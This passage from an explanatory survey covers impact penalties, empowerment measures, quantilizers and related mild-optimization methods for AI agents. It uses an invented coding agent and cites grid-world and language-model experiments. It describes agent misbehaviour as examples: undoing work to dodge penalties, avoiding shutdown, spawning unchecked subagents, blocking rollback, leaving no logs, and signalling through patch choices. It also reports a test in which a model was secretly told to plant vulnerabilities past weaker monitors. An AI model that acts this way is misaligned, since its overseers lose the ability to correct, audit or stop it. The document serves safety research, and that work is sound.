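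It would also be a poor guide to harm, because it counts only effects that the agent can sense. If the agent can't see customers' accounts, its ability to get their refunds wrong adds nothing to its score. Exact calculation also quickly becomes impractical, because the number of action sequences grows exponentially with their length, as *Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference* (2026) notes. With eight tools and 40 steps, there are 8⁴⁰ possible sequences, or about 10³⁶.

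*Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) avoids that calculation by measuring what agents actually do. Its measure, "effective empowerment", is the average mutual information between an agent's action and a randomly chosen later state, given the current state, without taking a maximum. The paper estimates this from text with a neural network that learns to treat different descriptions of the same state alike. In a text version of a grid game and the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, where the true values could also be calculated, the estimates had rank correlations with them of 0.80 to 0.94. Effective empowerment also correlated strongly with performance, including in web browsing and tool use, and the paper proposes it as a measure of general capability.

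Effective empowerment depends on the agent's choices, but it isn't a reliable measure of autonomy. It can't exceed the conditional entropy of the agent's actions in each state, so an agent that always does the same thing in a given state scores 0. In the games, the experimenters gave the agents different goals in different runs and left the goals out of the calculation, which added some of the variety in the agents' actions. A perfectly obedient agent could therefore score high because its user keeps changing the instructions.

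### The coding agent with and without a workflow

A simplified version of the invented example shows how much the measures differ. At each step the coding agent sees one of eight equally likely error messages, each requiring a different tool. The workflow cycles through the eight tools in a fixed order, regardless of the message. The free agent always picks the right tool. A third agent picks one of the eight uniformly at random. All scores are in bits per step.

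| Measure | Fixed workflow | Free choice | Die roll |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional entropy | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| A₀ | 3 if the order belongs to the agent, 0 if to the environment | 0 | 0 |
| MEG, for using the right tool | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Empowerment, if each tool has a visibly different effect | 3, or 0 if the harness blocks every other tool | 3 | 3 |
| Mutual information between message and tool | 0 | 3 | 0 |

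MEG distinguishes the free agent from the workflow here only because the workflow ignores the messages. If the job always needed the tools in the same order, the workflow would also score 3. Its mutual information in the last row would still be 0, because the messages would add nothing to what the instructions and step number already determine. Albantakis describes a similar measure, between an agent's sensors and its motors, as a common way to quantify how complex its behaviour is, but notes that the measure can fall when an agent relies on memory.

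Even this measure fails if the developer writes a table that assigns a tool to each message. An agent that follows the table behaves exactly like the free agent and scores 3 bits, though the developer made all the decisions. No measure based only on one agent's behaviour can distinguish these cases. One could instead give several models the same instructions and messages. Models that follow the table would all pick the same tools. If the models are only told to fix the test, and they all do as told but pick different tools, then the instructions left that choice open. Agreement would be harder to interpret, since models with similar training may make the same free choice.

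## Low impact as a limit on what an agent changes

Low impact is the design goal that an agent should complete its task while changing little else. If the agent's steps change little, a mistaken step does less harm, no matter who chose it. The designer subtracts a penalty for side effects from the agent's score, which gives the agent a reason to leave other things alone. This doesn't remove permissions or add reviews.

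*Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* (Armstrong and Levinstein, 2015) proposes that a very powerful AI should change so little that even a badly specified goal is safe. Without this limit, an AI could filter the spam from an email account by shutting down the internet. Its designers could forbid that, but the list of prohibitions would have to keep growing, because a more powerful AI would find more bad ways to satisfy the goal. A low-impact AI with the goal of making paperclips would make a few more paperclips and do nothing else disruptive.

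They write the AI's overall goal as

U = u − μR

where u is the score for the task, R is the penalty for impact and μ is the weight on the penalty. They cap u but not R, so that success at the task can't make up for an enormous impact. To use the formula, a designer has to choose a baseline (the state of the world to compare with), a measure of distance from that baseline, and the weight.

Low impact is a stricter aim than avoiding harmful side effects. In *Low impact versus low side effects*, Armstrong (2017) imagines that Venus warms by one degree while an AI is looking for a cure for cancer. An AI that only avoids harmful side effects can ignore the warming, because people would happily accept it in exchange for a cure. For a low-impact AI, the warming is a disaster, because only an immensely powerful system could have caused it. Most experiments test the less strict aim, using a few side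 effects that the experimenters already know are bad.

### Choosing a baseline

The simplest baseline is the state of the world when the agent starts. In the hypothetical payment service, customers keep making payments while the coding agent works. Each payment moves the service further from its starting state, so the agent could lower its penalty by blocking payments.

*Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) tests for interference in a small grid where a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi towards a hungry person. The agent earns 50 points for reaching a goal square. Taking the sushi off the belt counts as interference, and it neither helps nor delays the agent. On a scale where 1 is the desired behaviour and 0 is interference, an agent with no penalty scored 0.8. Agents penalized for departing from the starting state scored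 0 under both of the main distance measures, so the penalty made their behaviour worse.

Another baseline is the world in which the agent never acted. Armstrong and Levinstein use the world in which the AI was never switched on. They suggest sending its start-up signal through an unstable gas that has a tiny chance of stopping it, so that this world has a real probability. Customers would have made their payments in that world too, so the agent has no reason to block the payments.

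This baseline can lead the agent to undo its good work, which Krakovna and colleagues call offsetting. In their test, a vase will break when it reaches the end of a belt, and the agent earns 50 points for taking it off. The vase would have broken without the agent, so the agent is penalized for as long as the vase is intact. The agent takes the vase off, collects the points and puts it back on the belt. An agent with no penalty scored 0.98 on this test, and agents with any of several versions of the penalty scored 0. The coding agent might fix the failing test, collect the reward and then restore the bug.

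The stepwise inaction baseline avoids both problems by comparing each action with doing nothing for that one step. The penalty applies to each change once, when the agent makes it, and the agent gains nothing by reversing the change later. All the penalties that used this baseline did well on the sushi and vase tests.

An impact measure still has to cover delayed effects. If the agent puts a vase on a conveyor belt, the vase is intact at the next step and breaks later. To account for this, the measure can compare a simulation in which the agent takes the action and then stops with one in which it does nothing at all. If a coding agent introduces a rounding error that first costs a customer money at step 50, the simulations have to run at least to step 50.

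Doing nothing can also be a poor standard of safety. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of an agent driving on a winding road. Doing nothing would crash the car, so the agent is not penalized for spilling coffee in it. Stopping would similarly do damage if a coding agent were halfway through moving a database. Some offsetting is also useful. In *Low-impact agency*, Naiff and Goel (2023) point out that if a robot opens a door to fetch groceries, it should close the door again, but a purely stepwise comparison gives it no credit for doing so.

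### Relative reachability

Krakovna and colleagues measure distance by what the agent can no longer bring about. They define how reachable state y is from state x as

reach(x, y) = max E[g^N]

where N is the number of steps the agent takes to get from x to y, g is a discount factor, E is the average, and the maximum is over all the ways the agent could act. The value is 0 if the agent can never get there. If g is 1, it is simply the highest probability with which the agent can get there eventually.

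The penalty, called relative reachability, is the average loss over all n possible states:

d(s, s′) = (1/n) Σ max(reach(s′, y) − reach(s, y), 0)

Here s is the current state and s′ is the baseline. Suppose the invented payment service has a test that passes or fails and two log files with no backups. Each log exists or doesn't, so there are eight states, and at first the agent can reach all of them. Deleting one log puts four states permanently out of reach, for a penalty of 4/8, or 0.5. Deleting both puts six states out of reach, for a penalty of 0.75. Editing the test carries no penalty if g is 1, because the agent can change it back.

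A simpler measure than relative reachability checks only whether the agent can return to the baseline. It gives the maximum penalty of 1 for deleting either one log or both, so an agent that has deleted one has no reason to spare the other. Krakovna and colleagues tested both measures on a task in which the agent had to move a box without pushing it into a corner. The simpler measure failed with every baseline they used, while relative reachability passed with all of them. But computing relative reachability exactly requires comparing every pair of states, which is impractical for anything much larger than a small grid.

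### Attainable utility preservation

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, measure changes in the agent's ability to achieve goals. The designer gives the agent some auxiliary goals, which it doesn't pursue but uses to measure its impact. For each one, the agent estimates the best score it could still get after taking an action, and compares this with the best score it could get after doing nothing:

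Penalty(s, a) = Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

Here Qᵢ is the best attainable score on auxiliary goal i, s is the current state, a is the action, and ∅ means doing nothing. The method is called attainable utility preservation (AUP).

Suppose the coding agent has two auxiliary goals, keeping complete logs and making the service fast. If it does nothing, it could still score 10 on the first and 4 on the second. If it rewrites the logging code, it could score 7 and 9. The scores change by 3 and 5, a total of 8, so with a weight of 0.1 the penalty is 0.8. If the rewrite earns 1 point for the task, the net score is 0.2 and the agent does the rewrite. If it earns only 0.5, the net score is −0.3 and the agent does nothing.

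The published versions also scale this sum. The 2019 version can divide it by the total the agent could score after doing nothing, which is 14 here, so the penalty would be about 0.06. A later version averages it over the auxiliary goals, which gives 0.4. A weight of 0.1 therefore means little unless the designer also states the formula.

The auxiliary goals don't have to include the goal the designer really wanted. A robot that breaks a factory's machines makes many goals harder to achieve, probably including the designer's. Turner and colleagues therefore generated the auxiliary goals at random.

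The penalty counts gains in ability as well as losses, so the agent above is penalised for becoming able to make the service faster. An agent that expects its owner to switch it off also expects to achieve nothing afterwards. Avoiding shutdown would therefore only increase its attainable scores, and a penalty on losses alone wouldn't discourage it. Penalising gains also discourages an agent from giving itself new access rights, but Krakovna and colleagues note that it can get in the way of improvements people want.

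### Experiments in grids and SafeLife

Turner and colleagues tested AUP in five small grids. Four reward the agent for reaching a goal square, and the fifth rewards it for rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt. Each grid has a possible side effect that subtracts 2 points from a score the agent can't observe. The side effects are pushing a crate into a corner, bumping into a person, disabling the agent's off-switch, putting the rescued vase back on the belt, and stopping a pallet on its way to a person. The table shows which agents got the best possible outcome.

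| Agent | Crate | Person | Off-switch | Vase | Pallet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | Fail | Fail | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Full AUP | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| AUP without a model of the grid | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| AUP, starting-state baseline | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Fail |
| AUP, baseline of never having acted | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| AUP, losses only | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Pass |
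| Relative reachability | Pass | Pass | Fail | Fail | Pass |

Relative reachability did worse than AUP here partly because Turner and colleagues tested it with the never-acted baseline and counted only losses. They expect it would pass all five tests with AUP's design choices. Full AUP also had a perfect model of each grid and planned nine steps ahead. The version without a model failed the off-switch test because it compared only one step at a time, and the shutdown came later.

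By default the agents had 30 random auxiliary goals, but five were enough. This supports the idea that an agent's abilities to achieve different goals tend to be correlated, though only in grids with very few objects.

In *SafeLife 1.0* (2019), Wainwright and Eckersley called side effects "a large and unsolved problem" and introduced a harder test, SafeLife, based on Conway's Game of Life. Cells on a grid live or die depending on how many living neighbours they have. The agent can create or destroy cells, and even walking past a pattern can disturb it, with effects that spread over time.

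Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, had agents create grey cells or remove red ones. The task reward ignored green cells, and the experimenters measured side effects by how far the green cells ended up from where they would have been without the agent. AUP's single auxiliary goal was to raise a number computed by a neural network. The agent first explored at random for 100,000 steps, and the network learned to compress what the agent saw into that one number.

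The baseline was PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning method, trained without a penalty. On the task with randomly appearing yellow cells, AUP's side effects were 39% of PPO's and its reward was 111% of PPO's. On the three static tasks, its side effects were about 28%, 63% and 75% of PPO's. It earned less reward than PPO on one static task, the one where its side effects were 63% of PPO's.

A simple penalty for any change from the starting state reduced side effects more than AUP did on two of the static tasks. But when yellow cells kept appearing, the agent with the simple penalty wandered erratically and usually earned no reward. AUP's advantage is therefore clearest in a changing environment, which is also more like a live payment service. However, all the agents were tested on the levels they had trained on, and AUP doesn't prevent harmful mistakes during training.

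### Setting the weight

A designer could start with a weight on the impact penalty so high that the agent does nothing, then lower it until the agent becomes useful. Armstrong and Levinstein warn that this method may not be safe. A million small reductions might have no effect, and the next one could take the agent past the useful range into dangerous behaviour. For some tasks there may be no useful range, because even the news that an AI had done something could influence economic policy or AI research.

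Small changes in the weight did affect the agent's behavior in the experiments. In Turner and colleagues' grids, reaching the goal was worth 1 minus the weight, so the agent never went to the goal when the weight was above 1. In SafeLife, a weight of 0.1 worked well, 0.5 made the agent more cautious, and Turner and colleagues found that it stopped moving at higher weights. Krakovna and colleagues tried eight weights in each test and kept the one that gave the best results on the designers' true criteria, which included side effects hidden from the agent. A designer who could measure side effects that well in real use would have much less need for a general penalty.

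Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, adjust the weight while the agent is in use. Their method adapts AUP to language-model agents. In place of auxiliary goals it uses several overseers, such as smaller models, which score each action the agent might take. The penalty is the total difference between an action's scores and those of a cautious fallback action. After each choice, the weight changes by

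η(loss − α)

where the loss is 1 if the choice turned out badly and 0 if it didn't, α is the failure rate the designer will accept, and η sets the size of the adjustment. With η at 0.3 and α at 5%, a failure raises the weight by 0.285 and a success lowers it by 0.015. It takes 19 successes to cancel one failure, which is how the method keeps failures to about one in twenty.

The test used 300 real software issues from the benchmark SWE-bench Lite. For each issue, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote three patches with different amounts of effort. Half the time, Sonnet had a secret instruction to plant a vulnerability in the most thorough patch. Ten copies of the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 scored each patch, and each copy could read four randomly chosen files from the project. The patch that took the least effort was the fallback.

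| Rule for choosing a patch | Planted vulnerabilities deployed | Issues solved |
|---|---|---|
| Always the fallback | 0% | 12.0% |
| Penalty, 5% target | 5.0% | 14.3% |
| Penalty, 25% target | 21.0% | 19.7% |
| No penalty | 55.0% | 29.0% |

The method kept failures close to the target, but with a 5% target it removed most of the agent's extra usefulness. The middle patch never contained a planted vulnerability, so always choosing it would have been as safe as the fallback in this experiment. The loss of usefulness was smaller in a text adventure that lets players lie, steal and betray. With a target of 15%, the rate of avoidable ethical violations fell from 21.5% to 12.7%, and the agent earned about the same reward. With a target of 5%, the rate fell to 6.2%, but the reward dropped by about a quarter.

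This penalty measures how differently the overseers score two actions, which may have little to do with how much either action changes. A patch also incurs a penalty if the overseers consider it safer than the fallback. The method can respond only to failures that have been detected. Overman and Bayati acknowledge that it is poorly suited to very rare catastrophes, where a designer can't wait for the first failure before raising the weight.

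### Choosing which changes count

Every action physically affects everything, if only by moving some atoms. If an impact measure therefore gives every action the maximum impact, the penalty is always the same and doesn't influence what the agent does.

Armstrong and Levinstein's main answer is to describe the world with millions or billions of coarser variables, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. One version of their penalty is

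R = max |P(V | X) − P(V | ¬X)|

where V is a combination of values for all these variables, X means that the AI came on, and ¬X means that it didn't. Using probabilities excludes effects that nobody could have predicted. In their example, an AI makes breakfast for a capricious voter, who picks a candidate partly because there were apricots instead of biscuits, and this decides a close election. The effect is large, but it shouldn't count as high impact because the AI couldn't have foreseen it.

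Designers still have to choose which variables the impact measure uses. Naiff and Goel recount Armstrong's argument, in which an AI calculates that it has very slightly unbalanced the Earth and will shift the planets' orbits within a billion years. Killing everyone would be trivial in comparison if impact were measured by the mass displaced. The measure therefore has to reflect what people care about, although much of the appeal of low impact was that designers wouldn't have to specify this.

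Naiff and Goel think impact should still be easier to specify than human values. People who disagree about whether an invasion is good can agree that it is a big change. When they disagree about the size of a change, the designer can use the highest estimate. Overestimating the impact makes the agent less useful, but it is safer than underestimating it.

### Subagents and stand-ins

AUP needs no list of variables because it measures the agent's own abilities, but this creates a loophole, which Armstrong describes in *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated*. Suppose the coding agent writes a second agent, gives it separate credentials and lets it run without further control. The second agent could become very powerful while the coding agent's own abilities stay about the same, and so does its penalty. The coding agent may have to restrict the second agent somewhat to avoid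 a penalty for creating it, but Naiff and Goel report that loose restrictions are enough. Persuading a person to do the work could have the same effect.

A penalty based on the state of the world would also cover the second agent's actions, provided the baseline is a world in which the first agent was never switched on. With a stepwise baseline, the penalty no longer includes the second agent's effects once that agent exists, because it would keep acting whether or not the first agent did anything more.

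Two agents can also each calculate that they have no impact because the other would have acted. Suppose the company gives the same fix to two copies of the coding agent, and each will deploy it if the other doesn't. Each copy calculates that the fix would reach customers even if that copy did nothing, so neither receives a penalty for deploying.

Armstrong and Levinstein worry more generally that many low-impact AIs could together have a large impact. They suggest making each AI indifferent to whether the others exist, though they call this a patch for one particular problem. Each copy of the coding agent would then compare its deployment with a world in which neither copy acted, so the penalty would apply again.

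But the same indifference can remove the penalty when a job needs both agents. Armstrong and Levinstein use this deliberately in an example where two AIs aim a laser at an asteroid heading for Earth. One AI supplies the horizontal coordinate and the other the vertical, and each considers only worlds in which the other is off. The laser misses in those worlds, so each AI counts its own message as low-impact, and together they deflect the asteroid. A harmful job split the same way could also escape the penalty.

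In all these cases the agent still searches for the highest score, so it will use any loophole it finds in the penalty. Quantilizers instead limit that search by picking at random from the best fraction of a trusted set of actions.

### Low impact without review

None of these penalties requires a person to review the agent's work. The free-running coding agent could have an excellent impact penalty and still take all 40 steps, including the deployment, without review. The penalty would affect which changes the agent prefers, such as a one-line fix over a rewrite of the refund code, but its permissions would stay the same.

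The job includes a deployment, so the penalty's weight has to be low enough to allow one. A correct fix and a fix that rounds refunds wrongly may both change a single line. The penalty is larger for the wrong fix only if the agent predicts that it will send out money the company can't recover. Naiff and Goel stress that the agent calculates its impact using its own model of the world. If it misread the test at step 3, it will probably also misjudge the impact of its edit, which is when a reviewer would be most useful. A monitor outside the agent would need a better model of the consequences than the agent's to catch the error.

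Some penalties could make review harder. One of Armstrong and Levinstein's measures treats an AI as low-impact if later evidence doesn't reveal whether it was ever on. A coding agent with this penalty would have a reason to leave no logs. An impact penalty also gives the agent no reason to ask the developer questions, and may slightly discourage it from asking, because asking is an action with consequences.

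A designer can add review through the choice of fallback. Overman and Bayati allow the fallback to be deferring. If deferring means handing the decision to a person, a higher weight leads to more reviews, but it doesn't if the fallback is to do nothing or choose the smallest patch.

Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, keeps deference and low impact separate. A corrigible agent is one that accepts correction and shutdown. Nayebi's agent adds up five scores, with the largest weight on deferring to a human, followed by keeping the off-switch usable, telling the truth, low impact and finally the task itself. The low-impact score adapts AUP to an agent that can't observe everything:

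−(1/k) Σ |E_b[uᵢ] − E_b′[uᵢ]|

An action's impact score is the average change in what the agent expects for a set of auxiliary goals, comparing its beliefs about the world before and after the action. For example, if the goals are a working rollback and complete logs, and the agent's estimated chance of the first falls from 0.9 to 0.6 and of the second from 0.8 to 0.7, the score is −0.2, the average of −0.3 and −0.1.

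Nayebi considers a one-round game in which the agent can disable the off-switch and act, wait for a human's decision, or shut itself down, and proves that every optimal agent waits if the gaps between the weights on its scores are large enough. The agent waits because the deference score is +1 for waiting and −1 for either alternative, and the weight on that score is large enough to outweigh low impact and the task combined. A further theorem covers agents that work over many steps and create other agents. It gives an upper bound on the probability of a safety violation when the agent has learned each score with a small error.

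## Mild optimization as a limit on how hard an agent tries

Nayebi's agent, like most agents with an impact penalty, still searches for the highest total score and may exploit any errors in that score. Mild optimization is the goal of designing an agent that does its task without searching for the most extreme solution. Such an agent is less likely to find those errors. If someone tells it to paint one car pink, it should paint one car and stop, rather than fill the galaxy with pink cars or keep working for tiny improvements in its score.

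A designer would want both mild optimization and low impact. An agent that tries as hard as it can to reduce its impact may take strange measures to remove the last traces of it, while an agent that doesn't try very hard could still settle on a destructive plan.

### Capped scores and satisficing

Capping an agent's score may not limit how hard it tries. A designer might give the agent 1 if at least one car is pink and 0 otherwise, so that extra pink cars earn nothing. The agent can never be completely certain that it has succeeded, though, and a plan with a 99.99% chance of success has a higher expected score than one with a 99.9% chance. If some further precaution always raises the chance slightly, the plan with the highest expected score takes every precaution available to the agent. In the invented payment service, a coding agent with a capped score for a working fix might edit the deployment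 settings so that nobody can roll its fix back.

Satisficing, a term from Herbert Simon's work on human decisions, means accepting any plan that is good enough. A satisficing agent might accept any plan with an expected score of at least 0.95. It doesn't need to reach 0.9999, but the threshold doesn't rule out an extreme plan that does. It also allows a plan to write a second agent that maximizes the score. Which acceptable plan the agent picks depends on how it searches.

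*Bounded Rationality for LLMs* (2025) uses satisficing in a weaker sense, because its method, SITAlign, still maximizes one objective while keeping the others above acceptable thresholds. SITAlign steers a language model's answers as the model generates them. The paper tested the method in three setups with different preferences, but left open whether satisficing reduces overoptimization, in which optimizing an imperfect reward too hard makes the real results worse.

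### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a rule that does exclude most extreme plans. MIRI's *New paper* describes it as a formal version of satisficing. A quantilizer chooses an action in four steps:

1. It starts from a base distribution D, which gives the probability that some trusted source, such as a human doing the same job, would take each action.
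2. It ranks the actions by expected score.
3. It keeps the best actions, up to a total probability of q under D.
4. It picks one of these at random, in proportion to their probabilities under D.

A quantilizer with q = 0.1 picks at random from the top 10% of what the trusted source might do. At q = 1 it imitates the source, and as q approaches 0 it becomes a maximizer that considers only actions the source might take.

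The actions that remain after step 3 have a total probability of q, so step 4 has to scale their probabilities up by 1/q. The quantilizer's probability of taking any action a is therefore at most

P(a) ≤ D(a) / q

Now let c(a) be any cost, zero or more, that the score leaves out. Multiplying both sides by c(a) and adding up over all actions gives

Σ P(a) c(a) ≤ (1/q) Σ D(a) c(a)

The quantilizer's expected harm is at most 1/q times that of the base distribution. The designer doesn't need to know what the harm is, only that the base distribution rarely causes it. Suppose the base distribution comes from human developers, who would wipe the payment records in one fix out of a million. If the score wrongly ranks wiping the records as the best action, a maximizer would do it every time, but a quantilizer with q = 0.01 would still do it at most once in 10,000 fixes on average.

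*Embedded Agency* (2019) compares this to picking at random from a large heap of apples with one rotten apple in it. The pick is very likely safe, even though nobody has checked any particular apple.

No rule with the same guarantee gets a higher expected score than the quantilizer. Suppose a rule takes some action a with probability above D(a)/q. If that action has cost 1/D(a) and all others have cost 0, the base distribution's expected cost is 1 and the rule's is more than 1/q, which breaks the guarantee. So no action's probability can exceed D(a)/q. Within these limits, a rule gets the highest expected score by giving each action as much probability as allowed, from the top-ranked action down, until the probabilities sum to 1, as the quantilizer does.

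### Many decisions in a row

The risks of separate decisions add up. If the quantilizer with q = 0.01 makes 1,000 decisions, each with a risk of at most one in 10,000, the total risk is at most one in ten. This assumes that the base distribution is equally safe in every situation the agent reaches, but the agent's earlier choices may take it into situations where the trusted source has little experience.

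It also assumes that each decision does its harm separately. MIRI reports Taylor's finding that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games, and a small example shows why. An agent picks two numbers between 0 and 1, one at a time, and its score is their sum. The base distribution is uniform, and q is 1/8. If the agent quantilizes each choice separately, both numbers are always at least 0.875. The base distribution produces such a pair with probability 1/64, so a harm that occurs only with those pairs becomes 64 times as likely. If the agent quantilizes the pair as a whole, it picks from all pairs with a sum of at least 1.5, and no harm can become more than 8 times as likely.

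The gap grows quickly with the number of steps. If the agent quantilizes each of 40 steps separately with q = 0.01, the bound allows a particular harmful sequence to be up to 100⁴⁰ times as likely as under the trusted distribution, so it no longer limits anything. Quantilizing the complete 40-step plan keeps the factor at 100, but the agent then needs a trusted distribution of whole plans and a way to score them before it starts.

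There is a middle course if the costs depend on the states that the agent visits. Let Z(s) be the share of time an agent spends in state s, with later steps counting for less. The agent then chooses its policy (its rule for acting in each state) to maximize

average reward − η × max over s of [Z(s) for the agent / Z(s) for the reference]

where the reference is a trusted policy and η is the hidden cost that the reference might incur. Suppose developers leave the payment database without a backup 0.1% of the time, and a faster policy would do so 2% of the time. If no other state has a higher ratio, the maximum is 20, and with η at 0.01 the penalty is 0.2. The best policy needs to consider only the current state if the discounting is constant, though it may have to choose at random. A computer can find it in a time that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem, so this isn't fundamentally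 harder than ordinary optimization.

This still requires a list of states and a model of how actions lead from one state to another. It covers a harmful combination of steps only if the state records the earlier steps. A designer could include the whole history in every state, but the reference would almost never produce any particular history, so nearly any departure from the reference would receive a very large penalty.

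### Where a safe base distribution comes from

A uniform distribution over actions is rarely a useful base distribution. Random motor commands would almost never get a robot to make coffee, so q would have to be astronomically small for it to succeed, which would make 1/q enormous. Human demonstrations give a better base distribution. If volunteers steer the robot with a joystick and succeed half the time, a model that imitates the best quarter of their attempts should do better than they did.

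The coding agent's base distribution could be a model trained on developers' patches. The company would then have to know how often that model does serious harm. Testing can't easily confirm a rate as low as one in a million, because it would take about three million patches, all harmless, to be 95% confident that the rate is no higher. A model that imitates developers imperfectly may also make mistakes that none of them would.

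Human actions may not be a safe starting point either. MIRI notes that quantilizers do badly when ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low expected value. If people's actions have large hidden benefits and harms that roughly cancel out, a quantilizer can multiply the harms by up to 1/q without keeping the benefits.

Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, works out when quantilizing gives the best guarantee. The agent's real performance is its visible score plus a hidden part, on which the demonstrations lose at most k on average. If the hidden part can only be a loss, a quantilizer's real performance is at least its visible score minus k/q. Suppose imitating developers gives a visible score of 0.50 with k = 0.02, which guarantees 0.48. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 could lose 0.20 on the hidden part, so it needs a visible score above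 0.68 to have a better guarantee than imitation. If hidden losses are limited but hidden gains are not, plain imitation or plain maximizing has a better guarantee than quantilizing. If neither is limited, only imitation has a guarantee.

Carey also tested the method on three simulated tasks with human demonstrations and deliberately flawed scores. In one, a one-legged robot called Hopper was supposed to move forward and stay upright, but its score rewarded leaning forward, so an agent trained to maximize that score leaned until it fell over. The quantilizers beat the maximizers on all three tasks. Compared with plain imitation, the quantilizer with q = 0.01 did substantially better on Hopper, but quantilizers did somewhat worse on the other two tasks. One of those two, a pinball game, was the only task for which the theory gave a guarantee. That guarantee is for an exact quantilizer, so it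 didn't fully apply to these quantilizers, which were approximations learned from a limited set of recorded games.

### The output-bits argument

Critics of quantilizers have argued that a quantilizer is a perfect optimizer with a very narrow output channel, about log₂(1/q) bits wide, or 10 bits at q = 1/1024. If they are right, mild optimization restricts the agent's permissions, because it limits what the agent can output.

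The first half of the argument is that a narrow channel is enough to match a quantilizer. Suppose a random-number generator produces a numbered list of 8,192 samples from the base distribution. The list has a 99.97% chance of including at least one action from the best 1/1024. An optimizer that can see the list needs 13 bits to give that action's number, so it can match the quantilizer with 3 bits more than the formula gives. The number of extra bits stays about the same however small q is.

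A quantilizer can match an optimizer that is limited to a few bits of output. If the base distribution consists of random computer programs, a particular 10-bit program comes up about once in 1,024 draws. The best 10-bit plan therefore makes up about 1/1024 of the distribution, and a quantilizer with q slightly below 1/1024 will do at least as well. Critics concluded that quantilizers add little to the old idea of confining a powerful AI to a few bits of output.

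The second half fails for a base distribution made from human behaviour, because the quantilizer never picks a plan that no human would carry out, however few bits the plan takes to write down. The first half holds for any base distribution that a computer can sample. So a quantilizer with q = 1/4 resembles a human imitator that lets a superintelligence choose 2 bits of its random seed. With q = 1/1024, the optimizer's 10 bits select one of about a thousand patches that a developer might have written. The patch can be hundreds of lines long, but the base distribution supplies nearly all of it. If the optimizer sent 10 bits straight to the outside world instead, they could be a signal that sets off something else.

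A practical way to approximate a quantilizer is to draw N samples from the base distribution and let a strong model choose one. The chosen action can be harmful only if at least one of the N samples is harmful, so the risk is at most N times the base distribution's. Choosing from 100 samples therefore has the same upper bound on risk as a quantilizer with q = 0.01, even if the strong model deliberately picks the most harmful sample.

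Whether this counts as restricting a permission depends on where the limit is applied. Suppose the harness around the invented coding agent has one model write 1,024 patches, and a stronger model can only return the number of one of them. The stronger model then has a very narrow permission, but the system as a whole can still edit, test and deploy, so its permissions on the payment service haven't changed. If a single model writes the patch and quantilizes internally, the harness has no separate channel to restrict, and the developer has to trust the model's training.

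The bits also add up to 400 over 40 steps at 10 bits a step, enough to specify 50 characters of text or a short destructive command. The stronger model could convey them only through its choice of ordinary-looking patches, but the total is another sign that a limit on each decision can be much weaker over a long run.

### Building other agents and gaining power

A satisficer can meet its threshold by building a maximizer. MIRI argues that a quantilizer can avoid this problem, because handing the job to a maximizer isn't necessarily a good way to quantilize. If the base distribution makes this very unlikely, the quantilizer will rarely do it. For a coding agent, this defence may be getting weaker, since developers now routinely start other agents, and a base distribution drawn from their recent work would include that behaviour. *Embedded Agency* adds that a quantilizer has no special reason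 to keep the quantilizing rule when it improves itself or builds a new agent.

Results on power-seeking suggest a similar dependence on the base distribution. Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, prove that many ways of making decisions favour keeping options open for most possible goals. They illustrate this with a game of Pac-Man in which the player either dies to a ghost, reaches a cherry or reaches an apple. They assign values of 10, 5 and 0 to these outcomes in all six possible orders. A maximizer survives in four of the six. A satisficer that picks at random among outcomes worth at least 3 always survives in two and has an even chance in the other four, so it is never more likely to die than to survive.

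The proof also covers quantilizers, but only with a uniform base distribution over outcomes. Under that distribution, outcomes that require survival start with most of the probability because there are more of them. A base distribution in which people rarely seize resources or disable an off-switch isn't uniform, and the 1/q ceiling still applies. The result therefore shows that randomizing among good outcomes doesn't by itself remove the tendency to seek power, but not that a quantilizer based on human behaviour would have that tendency. The proof also counts all orders of values equally, so it provides little evidence about the goals designers would choose.

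### Aiming for a range instead of a maximum

*Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (Dima, Fischer and colleagues, 2024) describes an agent that does not maximize. It is given a set of acceptable results, called an aspiration. An agent buying fruit, for instance, might have to end up with ten oranges and apples in total and spend no more than 10 euros. It doesn't have to combine fruit and money into a single score.

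The agent only has to make its expected totals fall within the set. At each step, it picks a mix of actions and gives each action its own smaller target, so that the average of the targets stays inside the original set. For example, if the agent needs an expected total of 5 and has one action that leads to 3 and another that leads to 7, it can choose between them by tossing a fair coin. After seeing the action's result, it adjusts the target for the remaining steps. Dima and colleagues prove that this always works if the original target is achievable.

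A target range for the chance of success removes the incentive that made the capped score fail. If the range is 95% to 97%, the agent gains nothing by raising its chance to 99.99%. But the target doesn't exclude extreme plans, which can also have a 96% chance of success. Dima and colleagues choose among the plans that meet the target using separate safety criteria, which steer the agent towards more conservative actions. These criteria provide much of the protection that the base distribution provides in a quantilizer, but they are heuristics and don't put a comparable limit on hidden harm.

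Averages can also hide failures. An agent that should paint one car on average could paint none half the time and two the other half. The algorithm also needs a complete model of a finite environment in which no state recurs. The computation needed before a run grows only in proportion to the number of possible transitions between states, but a code repository has far too many transitions to list.

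### Penalties for departing from a reference model

The closest relative of quantilizing in common use is a penalty for departing from a reference model. When developers train a language model with reinforcement learning, they often subtract a penalty that grows as its outputs become less like those of the model they started from. The training then maximizes

average reward − λ × KL(new model, reference model)

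KL divergence is the average, over the new model's outputs, of the logarithm of how much likelier each output has become. The weight λ sets how strongly the penalty holds the model back. The best possible new model gives each output a probability proportional to

(reference probability) × e^(reward / λ)

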